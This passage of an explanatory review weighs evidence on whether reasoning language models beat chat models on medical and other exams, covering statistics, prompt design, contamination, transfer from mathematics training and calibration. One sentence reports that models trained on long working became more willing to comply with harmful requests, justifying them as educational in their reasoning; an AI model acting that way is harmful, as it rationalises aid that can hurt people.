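Clustering changes what the gastroenterology results can support. Simsek and colleagues give the 5.7-point gap between the groups an interval of 3.4 to 8.0 points, which again treats every answer as independent. They also print, for each pair of models, how many questions both got right and how many only one did, based on each model's most common answer. Those counts are enough to work out a paired interval for the groups:

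| Comparison, using each model's most common answer | Gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Two reasoning models and three chat models | 6.1 points | 2.3 to 9.8 |
| The same without Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2.2 points | −1.4 to 5.9 |

The full gap is thus unlikely to be due to chance in which questions were asked. Without Gemini, however, no clear difference remains. Both intervals also treat the five models as fixed, so they don't measure how the result would change with other models, and two reasoning models are a very small sample.

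Comparisons between pairs of models also give little evidence of a real difference. o1 correctly answered 15 questions that GPT-4o missed, and GPT-4o correctly answered 9 that o1 missed. A fair coin would produce a split at least this uneven about 31% of the time. Simsek and colleagues report a probability of 53% for this pair, which does not fit the counts, but neither figure suggests a real difference. None of the six pairings among the top four models meets the researchers' own threshold of 1%.

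### When the prompt hides the working

The gastroenterology prompt ended with the instruction to "provide the letter corresponding to your answer". A chat model that follows this instruction writes the letter immediately, without working through the problem first. A reasoning model given the same prompt can still write thousands of tokens of working in its separate thinking section before replying with the letter. A study of orthopaedic exam questions also used a letter-only prompt.

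Asking a chat model to show its steps can raise its score by more than the gap under study. On the finance exams described above, it raised GPT-4's scores by about 8 and 14 points. A rise half as large for the three chat models would erase most or all of the difference that Simsek and colleagues found. Newer chat models may gain less, because many of them show their steps by default.

Kitano and colleagues asked for "your answer and explanation", which is fairer but not ideal. A chat model that follows that order gives its answer first, so the explanation cannot improve it. Asking for the working first would avoid this problem.

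A letter-only prompt can help measure what written working adds, as long as the same model also answers with working. It is a poor way to measure what reasoning training adds, because anyone using a chat model can ask it to show its steps.

### What pooling many studies can and cannot fix

Meta-analysis combines the results of many studies, which reduces the role of chance. It removes confounding only if it can separate the effects of the competing causes.

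*Performance of ChatGPT and Large Language Models on Medical Licensing Exams Worldwide* (Kasagga, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025) combined 120 evaluations from 41 studies, covering ten exam systems and nine languages. The average was 95.4% for o1, 92.0% for DeepSeek-R1 and 89.4% for GPT-4o. But the averages for o1 and R1 each come from two evaluations, while GPT-4o's comes from twelve.

The exams differed as well. Both evaluations of o1 used the US licensing exam in English. Those of GPT-4o included exams from China and Japan, on which models scored about 7 to 8 points lower than on the US exam. A raw average therefore flatters o1. Kasagga and colleagues adjusted for this with a meta-regression, which estimates each model's score relative to GPT-4 while allowing for the exam:

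| Model | Average accuracy | Advantage over GPT-4 after adjusting for exam | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 95.4% | 12.1 points | 4.5 to 19.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.0% | 12.7 points | 5.2 to 20.3 |
| GPT-4o | 89.4% | 9.1 points | 5.5 to 12.8 |

The adjustment halves o1's lead over GPT-4o, from 6 points to 3, and the intervals overlap almost completely.

Kasagga and colleagues also ran a network meta-analysis, which compares two models through a third. If o1 beats GPT-4 by 12.8 points and GPT-4o beats GPT-4 by 6.7, the implied lead of o1 over GPT-4o is about 6 points, even if no study tested the two together. This method uses more of the data, but its estimates also reflect any differences besides reasoning between the models in each comparison.

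Neither method includes reasoning or release date as a variable. Each model has a single estimate that combines the effects of its age, size, data and reasoning. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1 from its own V3 base model, but the paper suggests that it was a refinement of GPT-4 and wrongly describes it as retrieval-augmented, meaning that it looks up documents. Errors like these would matter a great deal to anyone sorting the models by type.

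A later meta-analysis, *The performance of ChatGPT and other large language models on multiple‐choice questions* (Cheverko, Mavrych and colleagues, 2026), does not isolate the effect of reasoning either. It pooled 41 studies of biomedical questions in English and put every OpenAI model from GPT-4o to o1 in one group. That group averaged 90%, against 82% for GPT-4 and 59% for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Version explained about 55% of the variation in accuracy, but the newest group includes both chat and reasoning models, so that figure cannot be divided between reasoning and general progress. The 23-point rise from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was entirely between chat models. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 86%, the same as a group of Claude models that were mostly chat models.

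*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) shows what such an analysis could look like outside the exam literature. It examines how closely models match people's judgments about whom a driverless car should spare. The researchers first predicted the match from model size alone, then added other variables in turn to see whether the prediction improved. It improved when they added reasoning (p = 0.007), whose effect varied with size, but not when they added release date (p = 0.76). Moral dilemmas have no answer key, so the result doesn't carry over to exams, and models with reasoning may share other features that the equation leaves out. The method would work on exam scores if the data included both old reasoning models and new chat models.

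### Studies that come closer

Some exam studies use better-matched models. *MediQAl* uses French medical exam questions to compare DeepSeek-R1 with V3, which has the same base model. It also compares a Llama model trained on R1's output with an ordinary Llama of the same size, and o3 with GPT-4o, which are less closely matched.

Some of the questions test understanding or recall, and others need several steps of reasoning, which allows a second kind of control. More knowledge alone should raise scores on both types, whereas better reasoning should help more on the second. On multiple-choice questions with one right answer, chat models scored 5.5 points lower on the reasoning type than on the other, while reasoning models scored 2.2 points lower. The reasoning models' lead was therefore about 3 points larger on the reasoning questions.

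On open-ended questions, the average shortfall was nearly the same for both kinds of model, at 7.8 and 7.3 points. In the closest pair, however, it was 13.0 points for V3 and 9.5 for R1. This is some evidence that reasoning has a specific effect, but the effect is small, and the evidence depends on how well the labels separate the two types of question.

The exam study closest to a fair design compares two modes of one product. *Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes* (Diyasena, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 Instant and GPT-5.2 Thinking three times each on 193 questions from a UK exam for hospital doctors. The prompt contained only the question and its options, and both modes explained every answer without being asked. Instant got 94.8% right and Thinking got 97.2%.

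This 2.4-point difference is significant in one analysis but not in the other. The main test counted a question as right if the model answered it correctly at least twice in three tries. By that measure, the two modes differed on only seven questions, and Thinking was right on six of them. If the modes were equally accurate, a split at least that uneven would occur 12.5% of the time, so the result is not significant. A second analysis used all 579 answers from each mode, clustered by question, and gave p = 0.014.

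The second analysis uses more of the data. A majority vote counts two right answers out of three the same as three out of three, so it misses a small advantage in reliability spread over many questions. But the researchers had chosen the majority test as their primary analysis, and a single exam this easy provides little evidence whichever analysis is used. Both modes were right on 183 of the 193 questions, which left little room for a difference between them.

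A ceiling on scores distorts odds less than it distorts percentage points. Thinking's odds of a right answer were 1.9 times Instant's. On the kidney exam, GPT-5's odds were 3.0 times GPT-4o's. The comparison is rough because the exams differ in language and subject, but it fits the view that reasoning accounts for only part of the gap between models of different generations.

Diyasena and colleagues used the ChatGPT website, where they could not see the settings behind either mode, so they could not confirm that the modes differ only in how long the model works.

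Turning thinking on can have a much larger effect when the questions are harder. In *AstroAlertBench*, three large models, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-397B, gained between 7 and 12 points with thinking on, across 1,500 answers in each mode. Not all weaker models benefited. The task involves images and is not an exam, but it has fixed answers, and the gains cannot come from a newer or bigger model because each model was compared with itself.

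### How to design a fair comparison

A fair test would change only the working. In practice this involves several choices:

1. **One model, two settings.** Use a model whose thinking can be turned on and off, record its exact version, and test both settings over the same few days. Companies can update a model without notice, so Nananukul and Kejriwal logged the model identifier and time of every request.
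2. **Room to work in both.** Use the same prompt for both settings and ask for steps before the answer. Run a letter-only version separately, to find out how much the visible steps contribute.
3. **Matched token budgets.** Set a limit high enough that neither setting runs out, and report how many tokens each one used. Then give the setting without thinking the same total to spend.
4. **Repeated runs.** Ask each question several times at the model's normal settings and average the results for each question.
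5. **Paired, clustered statistics.** Subtract one setting's average from the other's on each question, and calculate the standard error from those differences. Questions that share a patient or a passage belong in one cluster.
6. **A free-text version.** Ask the same questions without their options, with a grader that does not know which setting wrote the answer.

Qwen3-8B used more than five times as many tokens per GPQA answer with thinking on as with it off. A test that matched token use would give the non-thinking setting five attempts at each question and take its most common answer. If thinking still scores higher, one long piece of working is better than several short ones; otherwise, the advantage came from the amount of computation. Setting the same token limit for each answer would be a different test, and a low limit would penalise thinking by cutting it off. As *Reasoning Concentrates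 Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) points out, comparing two settings of one model is valid only if both produce answers at similar rates.

Adding runs and adding questions reduce different kinds of noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025), from Meta, measures separately how much scores vary because a model changes its answers and how much they vary because of the choice of questions. Across more than 100,000 pairs of models, changing answers usually caused more of the variation, so averaging over runs helps a good deal. On a coding test with 164 problems, an unpaired test can distinguish two models that each solve about half the problems only if their scores differ by 11 points. Pairing the models' results by question lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over runs lowers it to between 2 and 4.

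Extra runs help less when a model rarely changes its answer, as in the gastroenterology study, and the only remedy then is to add more questions. A rule of thumb from the same work is that the standard error of a paired gap, with one run per question, is roughly √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) ÷ number of questions). At 80% accuracy, a 200-question exam cannot reliably detect a gap smaller than about 5.5 points. Detecting a 2-point gap reliably would take more than 1,500 questions.

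Some researchers try to avoid repeated runs by setting the temperature, which controls the randomness in choosing each token, to zero. Nananukul and Kejriwal did this for all 14 models, but Miller advises against it. Suppose a model answers one true-or-false question correctly 60% of the time and another 40% of the time. At zero temperature, it always gets the first right and the second wrong. Its answers stop varying, but the differences between questions grow, and averaging over runs can no longer reduce the error. Free software such as *evalci* (2026) calculates paired and clustered errors for model tests, so the statistics need no special expertise.

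Free-text questions remove the help that answer options give. They also keep strong models far from the ceiling that hampered the GPT-5.2 study, so a real difference can show in the scores. When Nananukul and Kejriwal withheld the options, average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%.

Even this design measures only what working at length adds to a model that already has reasoning training, and such a model may still reason with thinking off. In the MATH500 experiment by Wang and colleagues, the hybrid model scored only 9 points lower with thinking off. A version trained only on long working scored 86.7%, almost the same as the hybrid with thinking on and 34 points above the version trained only on short answers. The hybrid with thinking off was therefore a poor stand-in for a chat model, although its thinking mode was a good stand-in for a pure reasoning model.

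To measure the effect of reasoning training, researchers need versions of one model that differ only in that training, as in the experiment by Boizard and colleagues. Exam researchers who use commercial models seldom have access to them. They could get closer to this comparison by testing open models such as DeepSeek-V3 and R1 with the same prompt and enough questions.

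## Does the advantage carry over to new questions and other subjects?

A fair comparison on one exam does not show whether the reasoning model would lead elsewhere. Researchers need separate tests to check whether its lead holds on unseen questions of the same kind, shrinks when someone alters the wording or numbers, or disappears in subjects and tasks that its reasoning training did not cover.

### How contamination changes the gap

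If test questions leak into a model's training data, the model can answer some of them from memory. Suppose the leaked questions are as hard as the rest and the model gets every memorised question right:

score with leak = clean score + share memorised × (1 − clean score)

In this invented example, a chat model scores 50% on clean questions, a reasoning model scores 80%, and a model that has seen the leak has memorised a fifth of the test:

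| Who has memorised a fifth of the test | Chat model | Reasoning model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50% | 80% | 30 points |
| Reasoning model only | 50% | 84% | 34 points |
| Chat model only | 60% | 80% | 20 points |
| Both | 60% | 84% | 24 points |

Contamination, where test questions appear in a model's training data, narrows the score gap when it affects both models equally, because the weaker model has more wrong answers that memorization can correct. It widens the gap only when it raises the reasoning model's score more.

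That can easily happen, because the reasoning model is often newer and its training data may include tests that appeared after the chat model's data ended. *WorldReasoner* (2026), a test of forecasting, suggests how large the effect could be. One model predicted 69.2% of outcomes correctly without looking anything up, but only 52.7% when the researchers excluded 65 questions that were already under way before its training data ended.

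Test questions can also leak into the reasoning training itself. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat model trained on worked solutions. The model averaged 42.5% on six tests after training on 15,000 clean examples, and 53.3% after training on a slightly smaller set that included three copies of the tests. Its score on AIME 2025 rose from 21.7% to 40.0%. But training on 1.2 million clean examples raised the average to 61.2%, so clean training can raise scores more than leaked tests do.

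### Exams newer than the models

The simplest way to ensure the questions are new to the models is to use an exam that did not exist when they were trained. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the 2026 Korean CSAT Mathematics Exam* (2025) describes a strict version of this method, in which researchers collected Korea's college entrance paper as soon as it became public and tested the models immediately.

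*mmJEE-Eval* (2025) compares models' scores on older and newer versions of JEE Advanced, an entrance exam for engineering colleges in India. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 4 to 5 points lower on the May 2025 exam than on the 2019 to 2024 exams, while open models scored up to 2 points higher. The three leading models may have memorized some of the older questions, but the new exam may also have been harder for them, and with only 190 questions, a difference of this size could be due to chance. The drop is small compared with their lead of 28 to 37 points over the open models, which persisted on the new exam. However, this comparison is between leading commercial models and open models, not between reasoning models and chat models.

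*LiveK12Bench* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on Chinese high-school papers published in 2026. In mathematics, GPT-4o, the only model without a thinking mode, scored 35.0%, while the others scored between 79.0% and 88.3%. Model size probably doesn't explain the gap, since a model with 8 billion parameters scored 79.6%. Age is harder to rule out, because the GPT-4o version dates from November 2024 and the other models came out between August 2025 and February 2026. The results show that newer reasoning models do well on questions they are very unlikely to have seen, but not how much of the gap of at least 44 points comes from reasoning.

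A more recent example has even fewer controls. *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math* (Jung, 2026) describes a test for *The Korea Times* on the November 2026 Korean entrance exam. Claude Opus 5.5, on a paid plan at high effort, answered all 74 English reading and mathematics questions correctly. The free version of ChatGPT got all 28 English questions right but only 32 of the 46 in mathematics, with two wrong answers and 12 marked as unconfirmed. Claude ran Python code to check two of its answers, and Jung does not say which model or effort setting ChatGPT used. The result is good evidence that a current model can get full marks on a new exam, but it is little help in comparing reasoning models with chat models, because the free ChatGPT may have been either.

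Better evidence comes from AIME 2025, which is newer than the training data of Wen and colleagues' base model. As described earlier, reinforcement learning gave that model a lasting lead when both the final answer and the working had to be right.

A new exam can still resemble problems in the training data. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), a guide for researchers, distinguishes leaked test questions from task contamination, where the training data contains many problems of the same type. A model that has seen only three school-level word problems may have to reason about a fourth, but after 10,000 it may solve the next by routine. Each year's AIME resembles earlier ones, so a model could score highly on a new one by following a well-practised routine, even though it could not have memorised the answers.

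### Altered questions

Changing a question's wording, numbers or details tests whether a model relies on a familiar version of it. In 2024, *GSM-Symbolic* did this by replacing the fixed questions of GSM8K with many controlled variants, but the models it tested are long out of date.

*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compares 47 models on original and paraphrased questions. The researchers first checked that their method could detect a leak by applying it to 74 versions of Llama 2 that they had trained under known conditions, most of them with leaked test questions. In the 47-model comparison, contamination raised scores but seldom changed the ranking. A lead that depended on remembered wording should shrink or reverse when the wording changes, so the stable ranking is indirect evidence that most leads do not depend on it. The gap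 in points may still be wrong, because equal contamination narrows it without changing the order.

Liu, An and colleagues (2026), in *GENERAL365*, made larger changes. They started with 365 original problems that need only school-level knowledge, then made 1,095 variants by altering the surface story or the constraints. One problem gives 15 clues about five strangers' ages, clothes and home regions, and asks for the product of every age that one of them could have. The best of 26 models, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 62.8%. Two model families allow a comparison of thinking and chat versions:

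| Type of problem | DeepSeek-V3.2, lead of thinking version | Qwen3-Max, lead of thinking version |
|---|---|---|
| All problems | 17.3 points | 8.7 points |
| Unstated information | 22.7 points | 11.9 points |
| Space and time | 19.0 points | 18.2 points |
| Finding the best strategy | 25.8 points | 7.5 points |
| Misleading details or rules that defy common sense | 12.1 points | −1.5 points |

The advantage therefore extends to varied problems that need little specialist knowledge. It is weakest on problems that contain a misleading detail, which long reasoning does not reliably help a model ignore. On those problems, Qwen3-Max's thinking version scored 46.2% and its chat version 47.7%, a difference of about four questions, so the two were effectively level.

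The absolute scores are low partly because Liu and colleagues removed problems that top models solved easily. If those top models were reasoning models, the filter also removed many of the problems on which reasoning helps most, so the gaps in the table may understate their advantage.

In *LiveK12Bench*, Wang and colleagues also gave models images of whole exam pages instead of separated questions. GPT-5 scored 82.7% under standard conditions and 50.4% on papers with complex layouts, while GPT-4o scored 35.0% and 5.5%. The gap between them hardly changed, going from 48 points to 45. The standard figures are identical to those for the full mathematics set, so the lower scores may partly reflect harder questions as well as the format.

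None of these tests compares a reasoning model with a matched chat model on the same questions before and after changing only the numbers. The experiments that replaced the right option with "none of the others" come closer, and in them most reasoning models' scores fell less than those of most chat models.

### Training on mathematics and testing elsewhere

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested whether reasoning training in one subject helps in others. They trained versions of Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 mathematics problems, then tested them on other subjects. One version learned by reinforcement learning. Two others imitated correct solutions from the larger Qwen3-32B, one set written with its thinking mode on and the other with it off.

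| Training | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Non-reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7% | 30.2% | 45.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8% | 51.0% | 53.2% |
| Imitation, thinking on | 49.8% | 45.3% | 21.1% |
| Imitation, thinking off | 32.3% | 45.2% | 29.0% |

"Other reasoning" covers graduate-level science, coding, planning and healthcare exams. The non-reasoning tasks include conversation about a passage, following instructions and spotting false statements. The paper gives the reinforcement-learning average for other reasoning as 60.0%, but the four scores that make up that average have a mean of 51.0%.

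On these figures, reinforcement learning on mathematics improved everything, while imitation lowered the score on non-reasoning tasks, by more than half with thinking on and by more than a third with thinking off. Huan and colleagues found a similar pattern among existing models, using a transferability index:

index = average relative gain on other tasks ÷ average relative gain on mathematics × 100

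All nine imitation-trained models in the comparison have a negative index on non-reasoning tasks, and five of six models trained by reinforcement learning have a positive one. The sign of the index is more informative than its size. For example, the version that imitated answers with thinking off has an index of 741.5 for other reasoning, although its coding and healthcare scores fell. Nearly all of that figure comes from one planning test, where its score rose from 10.7% to 69.3%.

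Changes that large probably reflect the form of the answers as well as ability. A base model hasn't been trained to answer questions, so it may fail a multiple-choice test only because it doesn't state a clear choice. When the planning test is excluded, the gain on other reasoning falls from 21 points to 9.5 for reinforcement learning, and from 15 points to less than 1 for imitation with thinking on. But that imitation-trained model scored only 2.3% on a test of telling true statements from false ones, where guessing should get about half right. It had probably begun to write long working where the grader expected a short answer.

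Huan and colleagues' analysis of word choice supports this. When the task was to write a resignation email, reinforcement learning had changed the ranking of only 14 tokens in the model's reply, while imitation had changed 158, including many instances of "wait" and "alternatively", which have no use in an email.

### Later challenges to the finding

Studies from 2026 cast doubt on whether imitation causes the weak transfer. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, found the same weak transfer after one pass through about 20,000 mathematics examples. When they continued to eight passes, scores on several other subjects fell at first, then recovered and ended above the base model's. Huan and colleagues had stopped after one and a half passes, which may have been close to when scores were lowest.

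Ren and colleagues also trained a version on the same solutions with the long working removed, so that only the step-by-step summary and answer remained. The results for Qwen3-14B show what the working itself adds:

| Test | Base model | Trained on summaries only | Trained with long working |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 44.1% | 48.3% | 63.3% |
| Coding | 37.5% | 40.3% | 55.1% |
| MMLU-Pro | 61.8% | 69.1% | 74.4% |
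| Following instructions | 64.2% | 71.7% | 68.9% |

This comparison is some of the best evidence that reasoning carries over, because both versions learned from the same mathematics problems and the same teacher. Training with long working added about 15 points in science and coding, which were absent from the training data. Even training on working from a simple arithmetic game raised the GPQA Diamond score to 53.0%, so the model had probably learned general habits such as checking and backtracking. Weaker models gained less. Training with long working also made the models more likely to comply with harmful requests, sometimes after they had justified the request as educational in their working.

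Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, found another imbalance. Reinforcement learning typically trains on several attempts at each problem (eight in their case), while imitation trains on one solution. When they gave a 7-billion-parameter model about 138,000 examples to imitate, as many as reinforcement learning had used, imitation transferred about as well as reinforcement learning. Imitating examples from a mixture of sources worked better still. But 90% of the best mixture came from a model that had already had reinforcement learning, so the result does not show that imitation could replace it. One of their imitation-trained models also scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, well below random guessing, so answer format is a problem here too.

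Reinforcement learning is also less safe for other skills than the first results suggested. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, reused Huan and colleagues' mathematics data with two models:

| Test | Qwen3-14B-Base, before and after | Gemma 3 12B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 75.5% → 87.4% | 80.9% → 82.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | 42.4% → 47.3% | 38.1% → 35.9% |
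| Competition coding | 21.0% → 23.6% | 24.4% → 21.0% |
| Tool use | 30.9% → 22.7% | 43.3% → 52.6% |
| Following instructions | 66.2% → 59.6% | 69.3% → 68.1% |

The Gemma model was already a chat model, so it is more relevant to the gap between chat and reasoning models. It gained little in mathematics and got worse in science and coding. Imitation hurt Gemma more than reinforcement learning did, but gave Qwen a better GPQA Diamond score (56.1%). *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) also reports solid gains on unseen mathematics but negligible ones in code and science, and larger models became worse at logic puzzles. In *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025), reinforcement learning preserved other skills better than imitation did, but gains outside mathematics were also limited.

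Training on mathematics can therefore improve a model's performance in other subjects, but not reliably. The effect depends on the starting model, the amount of training and the target task. Many commercial reasoning models are also trained on code and other problems with checkable answers, so they depend less on transfer from mathematics than the models in these experiments.

### Which questions need working

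Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI, writes no working, so comparing it with language models helps to show where working matters. It receives a question with a list of options and returns a probability for each option. *Specialized Decision Models vs. General-Purpose LLMs* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared Jev with 19 language models on 13 multiple-choice tests. Six of the 19 were recent leading models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5.

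| Test | Jev | Median of the six leading models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 91.3% | 92.5% | −1.2 points |
| MMLU-Pro | 82.3% | 88.1% | −5.8 points |
| AQuA-RAT (mathematics word problems) | 83.1% | 91.0% | −7.9 points |
| MathQA (mathematics word problems) | 75.0% | 92.7% | −17.7 points |

Jev also had the highest score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and on a corrected version of MMLU. But it came last on MathQA, slightly behind Mistral 7B, a small, old model that scored 31.5% on MMLU-Pro.

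Li and colleagues suggest that the other models can work through calculations in writing, while Jev must choose an answer immediately. They did not test this explanation, and Jev differs from the other models in other ways too. But the pattern fits Wang, Ma and colleagues' finding that a chain of thought helped GPT-4o far more on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU.

A chat model can do almost as well as a reasoning model on some questions that need step-by-step working. On MathQA, the chat model DeepSeek-V3 scored 87.8% with its ordinary steps, and the reasoning model R1 scored 88.8%. On GPQA Diamond, however, R1 led by about 12 points. Many of the scores for older models come from other publications that used different prompts, so the comparison is rough.

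Liu and colleagues' General365 problems need little knowledge but many steps, which makes them nearly the opposite of MMLU's. The thinking versions clearly led overall on General365, and Jev scored high on knowledge tests. Together, these results suggest that the number of dependent steps in a question is a better predictor of how much reasoning helps than the question's academic level.

### Following instructions

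Many everyday requests are easy to understand but have strict rules about form, such as using exactly 100 words or no commas. In *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, Senthil Kumar (2026) tested five Qwen3 models, from 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters, on requests like these. Each model answered the 541 prompts in IFEval, a test set whose requirements a program can check, with thinking on and off.

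Thinking lowered the share of prompts with every requirement met by between 0.6 and 3.5 points. This small average hides larger changes, because between 10% and 20% of prompts switched from pass to fail or the reverse. For the 14-billion-parameter model, thinking fixed 4.8% of prompts and broke 5.4%. Some of these switches might have followed any small change to the prompt, but the type of requirement made a consistent difference:

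| Pairs of answers compared | Share of pairs kept | Planning | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | +5.3 points | −8.5 points |
| Lengths within 30% | 58% | +4.5 points | −1.6 points |
| Lengths within 20% | 43% | +3.6 points | −1.8 points |
| Lengths within 10% | 24% | +4.7 points | −2.3 points |

Planning requirements involve counting or coordinating parts of the whole answer. Precision requirements depend on exact local form, so one stray punctuation mark means failure. With thinking on, final answers were longer on average, which gave the models more chances to slip. When Senthil Kumar compared only answers of similar length, most of the precision loss disappeared, but the planning gain remained. The matching leaves out the cases where thinking changed the length most, so it cannot prove that length caused the rest of the loss.

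Senthil Kumar sorted the requirements into these groups after seeing the Qwen3 results, so the split in those models partly results from the grouping. Four of Tencent's Hunyuan models are a fairer test because the groups were already fixed. With thinking on, they gained 11 to 20 points on planning and lost 5 to 10 on precision. Their overall scores stayed level or rose by up to 3.3 points, so whether thinking helps on average depends on the model and the mix of requirements.

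## Are the answers of higher-scoring models more dependable?

An exam score gives the share of questions that a model answers correctly. Someone relying on a single answer also needs to know how sure the model is, whether it would give the same answer again, and whether the question can be answered at all. The genetics problem above can illustrate the four properties involved:

- Accuracy is the share of right answers. A model that solves 80 of 100 such problems has an accuracy of 80%.
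- Calibration is the match between stated confidence and accuracy. If a model gives 50 of its answers a confidence of 90%, about 45 of them should be right.
- Consistency is whether a model performs equally well when someone repeats a question or changes it slightly. A model that answers 20/400 ten times out of ten is perfectly repeatable and always wrong.
- Abstention is declining to answer. If the examiner forgets to mention that one person in 400 has the cancer, nobody can calculate the share of carriers, and a good reply points out what is missing.

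### How to score confidence

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into groups by stated confidence and compares each group's confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = sum over all groups of (share of answers in the group × |accuracy − average confidence|)

The Brier score works on single answers, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

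Lower is better for both. Suppose three invented models each get 7 questions out of 10 right:

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on every answer | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 70% on every answer | 0 | 0.21 |
| 90% on the right answers, 20% on the wrong ones | 0.13 | 0.02 |

The model that always states 70% has a perfect ECE, but its confidence doesn't help identify which three answers are wrong. The model in the last row has a worse ECE but is far more useful. The Brier score and a third measure, AUROC, both reflect this. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for the first two models and 1 for the last.

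Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, cautions that ECE can change materially with the number of groups. Ravikumar also warns that a model that answers only when it is confident will look better calibrated for that reason alone, so reports should give the share of questions attempted alongside any calibration figure.

### Confidence on an orthopaedic exam

Diniz, Yokoe and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning‐optimised large language models reach near‐expert accuracy on board‐style orthopaedic exams*, tested seven models on 702 text-only multiple-choice questions from Orthobullets, a study site for orthopaedic surgeons. The prompt asked for only a letter and told the model to pick an answer even if it was unsure. For 400 of the questions, a second prompt showed the model its own answer and asked it to rate its confidence in that answer from 0 to 1. The researchers also repeated about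 75 questions to see whether the answers changed.

OpenAI's o3 scored 93.6% and GPT-4 scored 69.7%. All the models that Diniz and colleagues class as reasoning models beat GPT-4 by at least 14 points. The lead held at every level of difficulty, although o3's accuracy fell from about 98% on the easiest questions to 86% on the hardest. The error rate was 30.3% for GPT-4 and 6.4% for o3, a relative reduction of about 79%. Diniz and colleagues report this reduction as 34%, which is the relative rise in accuracy (93.6 ÷ 69.7 = 1.34).

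GPT-4 is also about two years older than o3, and the questions are public, so this gap has the same weaknesses as those in other exam studies. The confidence figures are the more unusual part of the work:

| Model | ECE | Brier score | Answers that changed on repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.181 | 0.083 | 5.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.054 | 0.081 | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4, extended thinking | 0.040 | 0.094 | 2.7% |
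| Claude Opus 4 | 0.023 | 0.115 | 1.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.044 | 0.132 | 1.4% |
| GPT-4o | 0.062 | 0.143 | 1.4% |
| GPT-4 | 0.214 | 0.281 | 2.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.348 | 0.358 | 0.0% |

The most accurate model, o3, has almost as large a calibration error (ECE) as GPT-4. GPT-4 was over-confident, but o3's error must be mostly under-confidence. Confidence cannot exceed 100%, so in any group of answers it can exceed accuracy by no more than the group's error rate. Over-confidence can therefore add no more to the ECE than the overall error rate, which is about 0.06 for o3. At least 0.12 of o3's 0.181 must come from under-confidence. If its accuracy on the 400 questions was close to 93.6%, its average stated confidence was between 76% and 88%.

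Under-confidence is safer than over-confidence, but it makes the confidence figures less useful. Someone who rechecked every answer with a stated confidence below 90% could spend much of their time on answers that were already right. If o3 had stated 93.6% every time, its Brier score would have been about 0.060, better than the 0.083 it got with varying confidence. The method may be partly responsible, since the second prompt contained only the question and the chosen letter, so the model had to judge its answer without the working that had led to it.

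Extended thinking made no clear difference to Claude Opus 4's calibration. Its ECE was 0.023 without thinking and 0.040 with it, and the 95% intervals overlap (0.006 to 0.049 and 0.020 to 0.065). GPT-4o, a chat model, was much better calibrated than o3, a reasoning model. On this exam, neither type of model was consistently better calibrated than the other.

The models changed too few answers to be ranked on how often they do so. Gemma changed none, and the others changed between one and four each. With four changes in about 72 questions, o3's true rate could be anywhere from 2% to 13%, and Gemma's could be 5%. The temperature settings also differed. The researchers used zero where they could, but o3 did not allow it and extended thinking required a temperature of 1. Repeatability is also a poor substitute for calibration, since Gemma had the worst ECE and the worst Brier score despite never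 changing an answer.

### Does working at length improve stated confidence?

A more controlled comparison favors reasoning models. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with chat models built on the same base models, all with about 32 billion parameters. Each model worked through a question, assessed its own answer and chose one of ten confidence levels, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". Across six sets of questions, the reasoning model did better on every measure of calibration in 33 of the 36 comparisons.

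Higher accuracy does not explain the reasoning models' better calibration. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, a Qwen model trained on R1's output was about as accurate as its chat counterpart (72.7% versus 71.8%), but its ECE was 0.042, compared with 0.129 for the chat model. The chat model gave a confidence of about 85% or 95% to more than four fifths of its answers. On another set of factual questions, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was better calibrated than its chat counterpart even though it was 7 points less accurate.

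One of the six pairs, Qwen3, is unreliable. Yoon and colleagues print the same 16 figures for Qwen3 with thinking on as for QwQ, a different model, so one of the rows is probably a copying error. Without Qwen3, the count is 27 out of 30.

The three exceptions all involved AUROC on multiple-choice questions, and Yoon and colleagues trace them to the answer options. When a chat model's result matched an option, the model tended to state 95% confidence. When no option matched, which indicated that something was wrong, it picked the nearest one and stated 85%.

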